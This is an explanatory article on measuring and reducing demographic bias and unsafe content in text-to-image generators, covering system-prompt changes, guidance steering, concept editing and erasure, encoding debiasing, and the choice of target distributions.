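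The four image generators that use language models had higher bias scores at every level of detail, and their images also matched the prompts better. This comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two sets of models also differ in training data and design. Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test, and it lowered the average score only from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5. The system prompt therefore contributes to the bias in these two models, but most of the bias has other sources.

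The team also tried several replacements. Their own method, FairPro, asks the language model to identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new system prompt that varies only what the user left open. These are the results for prompts that name an occupation and nothing else:

| Change | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 | Match to prompt, Qwen-Image | Match to prompt, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
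| None | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| System prompt removed | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.272 | 0.269 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.277 | 0.262 |

The fixed instruction to be fair increased bias in both models, so a developer who adds one without measuring the outputs could make the problem worse. Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect on bias, perhaps because the rewrites were often vague. For example, "A doctor" could become "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which names no group for the generator to draw.

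FairPro reduced bias the most, and added only 5 per cent to Qwen-Image's running time and 23 per cent to SANA's. But the bias scores remained high. Part of this is unavoidable, since ten images cannot contain exactly equal numbers of three genders or seven ethnicities. FairPro hardly changed age bias. Across all the prompts, Qwen-Image's score for age fell from 0.978 to 0.958.

### Steering away from unwanted content

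Developers can also leave the prompt unchanged and change how the sampler uses it. In ordinary guidance, the sampler estimates the noise with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference, d(c) = e(x, c) − e(x, null), by a factor s. The guided estimate is e(x, null) + s · d(c).

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method developed by Schramowski and colleagues, makes a third estimate for a text u that describes unwanted content, and subtracts its effect:

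e = e(x, null) + s · [d(c) − μ · d(u)]

In the tests, u was a list of about 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "drug use". The weight μ is calculated separately for each element of the noise estimate. It is zero where the prompt already steers the image away from the unwanted content, so a harmless picture should change little. A threshold determines how readily the correction applies.

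The correction can also start partway through sampling. The weakest of the four settings applies no correction for the first 15 of about 50 steps, so that the overall composition forms first and only details change. The strongest setting corrects from the start. For a prompt that would otherwise produce nudity, the medium setting might add a bikini and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

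The team tested the method on their I2P prompts. They also measured quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike:

| Setting in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images classed as inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

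The researchers believe that most of the images flagged at the maximum setting were false alarms. A simpler technique, which replaces the empty text in the guidance formula with the list of unwanted terms, reduced the rate to 18 per cent but changed the images more.

FID worsened at every step, yet the paper concludes that people slightly preferred the corrected images. In about 63 per cent of comparisons, they rated the corrected image "better or equal" in quality. This figure includes ties, so it does not show a preference. If people had called a quarter of the pairs equal, for example, about 38 per cent would have favoured the corrected image and 37 per cent the original.

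The method also reduced an inherited bias. With the prompt "[country] body", the average share of nude images fell from 35 to about 9 per cent, and the share for Japan fell from over 75 to 12 per cent. But countries with more nude images before the correction still tended to have more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52), so the method suppressed nudity without removing the model's association between nudity and particular countries.

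Schramowski and colleagues got the best results by combining the method with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data. They warn that others could use similar techniques for censorship, and urge anyone who adopts their method to state what it suppresses.

OpenAI used a related technique in DALL·E 3 for harmless prompts that produced suggestive pictures. When its image classifier flagged a picture, the system generated it again, using the classifier to steer the sampling away from such content. OpenAI reports that with this and other safeguards, only 0.7 per cent of a set of prompts designed to cause the problem still produced suggestive pictures.

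Newer generators need different tools because they combine text and images in another way, and many also edit uploaded pictures. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how unsafe content develops in two versions of FLUX.1. When the model generates from text alone, the prompt largely sets the content in the first three steps. When it edits a picture, the uploaded picture influences most of the process, so a method that corrects only the text's effect can miss unsafe content in the upload.

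Yang and colleagues therefore look for unsafe areas in the emerging image and limit how much information flows into them. They report that this removed unwanted concepts 91 per cent of the time in generation and 77 per cent in editing.

### Steering towards a chosen group

The same arithmetic can change who appears. For Fair Diffusion, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, add a push towards one group g and away from another group h. In simplified form:

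e = e(x, null) + s · d(c) + a · [d(g) − d(h)]

The strength a controls the size of the push. For each image, the system chooses at random which group to favour. If it favours women half the time and the push always works, half of the images will show women. For 30 per cent, the user sets the probability to 0.3. The prompt stays the same, and the system uses a lookup table to find which occupations need correcting.

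Fair Diffusion tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations, of which 64 leaned female and 86 male. Before the correction, the typical occupation in each set was well outside the paper's fair range of 46 to 54 per cent women. The method moved both sets towards an even split and brought examples such as "designer" within the range.

This approach requires someone to list the occupation and the groups in advance. The team's definition of fairness also covers only one trait with two values, and they acknowledge that balancing several traits with more values at once is harder.

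### Fine-tuning, editing and erasing

Prompt changes and steering have to run every time someone generates an image, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave them out, whereas a change to the parameters stays with the model.

One option is to fine-tune the model towards a target mix of people. The usual training loss cannot do this, because it scores each item separately and a single picture of a male engineer is not an error. Shen and others (ICLR 2024) used what *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls a "distributional alignment loss". Such a loss scores many generated images together. If the target is an even split and eight of ten engineers are men, fine-tuning changes the parameters so that women become more likely. Fu and colleagues say that fine-tuning methods strongly reduce bias but need access to the model's internals and considerable computing power.

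A cheaper option is to edit only the cross-attention layers, where the image network takes in the encoded text. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *ESPRESSO*, summarise a method called Unified Concept Editing, which looks for new weights W′ that minimise

Σ ‖W′u − Wv‖² + Σ ‖W′k − Wk‖²

W is the original set of weights, u is the encoding of an unwanted concept, and v is the encoding of an acceptable substitute. The first sum makes the edited model treat the unwanted concept as if it were the substitute, so that "R2D2" might produce a generic robot. The second sum runs over concepts k that should stay as they are.

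The same edit can debias a concept as well as remove one. For debiasing, u would be an occupation such as "doctor", and the substitute would be a version of "doctor" adjusted until it no longer leans towards one gender. In both cases, the formula directly protects only the concepts that the developer lists.

Other methods erase a concept by training the model further. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* trains the model to produce nearly the same noise estimate for an unwanted concept as for an empty prompt. Once the two estimates match, d(u) is zero, and raising the guidance scale no longer brings the concept back.

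Das and colleagues compared six methods that alter the model and found a trade-off between removing a concept and preserving other images. People can also often recover an erased concept.

Their alternative, ESPRESSO, filters finished images by checking whether CLIP places each one closer to the unwanted concept or to an acceptable counterpart. It does not change the model, so it does not damage the model's other images. Across 11 concepts, it missed between 14 and 53 per cent of unwanted images and wrongly flagged 1 to 8 per cent of the others.

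### Removing group information from the encoded prompt

FairImagen changes the text encoder's output, so it needs no retraining. Fu and colleagues use a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", to find the directions in the encodings that distinguish the groups. They then remove most of the information along those directions from the encoding of every new prompt, while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

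Removing this information can, on its own, produce people who look like a blend of the groups. The method therefore adds back a random amount of a group's direction so that individual images show clearer differences.

The researchers tuned the method on 20 professions and tested it on 100 others in Stable Diffusion 3, with 12 images for each. Their evenness score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears. The results for gender were:

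| Method | Evenness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| "Please avoid gender bias" added to the prompt | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Gender named in each prompt, in equal numbers | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

For two genders, a score of 0.167 means that the more common gender makes up 92 per cent of the people generated for an average profession. FairImagen reduced this share to 72 per cent.

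An unbiased model, which would generate a woman or a man with equal probability each time, would average about 0.77 on this test rather than 1, because the split among 12 images varies by chance. FairImagen therefore closed roughly two-thirds of the gap to an unbiased model, with small losses in image quality and in match to the prompt.

FairImagen did less for race, raising evenness from 0.193 to 0.389. These scores come from a single guidance scale, 7.0, which is near the top of the range Kim and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3. They found that guidance changes each group's share, so FairImagen may perform differently at weaker settings.

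Naming a gender in each prompt worked best and did not reduce image quality. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because someone has to write the prompts by hand. The manual work is a weak objection, since OpenAI had automated much the same idea for DALL·E 2 three years earlier. A stronger objection is that the method changes prompts it should leave alone.

### What a correction can make worse

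Reducing bias in one trait can increase it in another. Fu and colleagues also tested an existing method, FairQueue, on gender and race together. Evenness rose from 0.193 to 0.340 for race but fell from 0.163 to 0.057 for gender. FairImagen improved evenness for both traits, but each by less than when it corrected that trait alone, and the pictures' backgrounds and styles became less consistent.

Naming a group in a prompt can also introduce a stereotype of it. Park and colleagues found that when a prompt specified one trait, bias in the others rose. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. A system that adds "female" to half of its prompts could balance gender but make the women look more alike.

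The added word can also change how other people in the picture look. OpenAI gives the example of a concert scene with a violinist of unspecified race and a guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian as well, but describing him as African did not have this effect.

General words have their own associations. When Bansal and colleagues added "from diverse cultures" to wedding prompts, Stable Diffusion's score for the gap between Western and non-Western images fell from 0.92 to 0.33. In the training captions they examined, "culture" appeared with "Indian" 394 times and with "Chinese" 322 times, but with "Western" only 75 times. The model may have learned the stereotype that "culture" means somewhere outside the West.

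Debiasing can make images less accurate when a prompt implies a group without naming it. Fu and colleagues tested "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Naming a gender in each prompt produced some women, while FairImagen still produced mostly men. They count this as a success for FairImagen because the encoded prompt kept its implied gender. The blacksmith is a less convincing example than the Pope, since medieval blacksmiths were usually, but not always, men. A method that preserves strong associations does not distinguish stereotypes from rules or historical facts.

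### Which mix of people to aim for

All of these methods need a target, and developers disagree about what it should be.

Friedrich and colleagues use equal shares in their tests. The best argument for this is that any firefighter would satisfy a request for "a firefighter", so women need not be rare in the pictures just because employers have rarely hired them. Equal shares also require no employment statistics, which many countries and occupations lack. The weakness is that the result depends on the categories. Fu and colleagues use five racial groups, which gives each a target of 20 per cent, while Park and colleagues use seven ethnic groups, which gives each about 14 per cent. Park and colleagues call the choice of a fair distribution an open question.

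Supporters of matching real-world shares can reply that people learn from pictures what the world is like. If half of all generated chief executives were women, the images would suggest that women had reached equality in that job when they had not. Gemini's historical pictures were an extreme case of this. But someone has to choose which part of the world to match. OpenAI's weights for DALL·E 2 followed the world's population, which differs from the population of any one country and from the population of firefighters. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI acknowledged that its default might not match the make-up of any specific culture or region.

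The third option is to let users decide. A history teacher and an advertiser may need images of different people from the same prompt, and no single setting can serve both. Friedrich and colleagues add that user control gives users back some of the power over these systems held by the few organisations that can afford to build them. Platformer predicts that chatbots will learn users' preferences over time and show them more of what they want to see, "for better and for worse". Someone who expects every doctor to be a man might then never see a woman in the role. Many users will express no preference, so the provider still has to choose a default.
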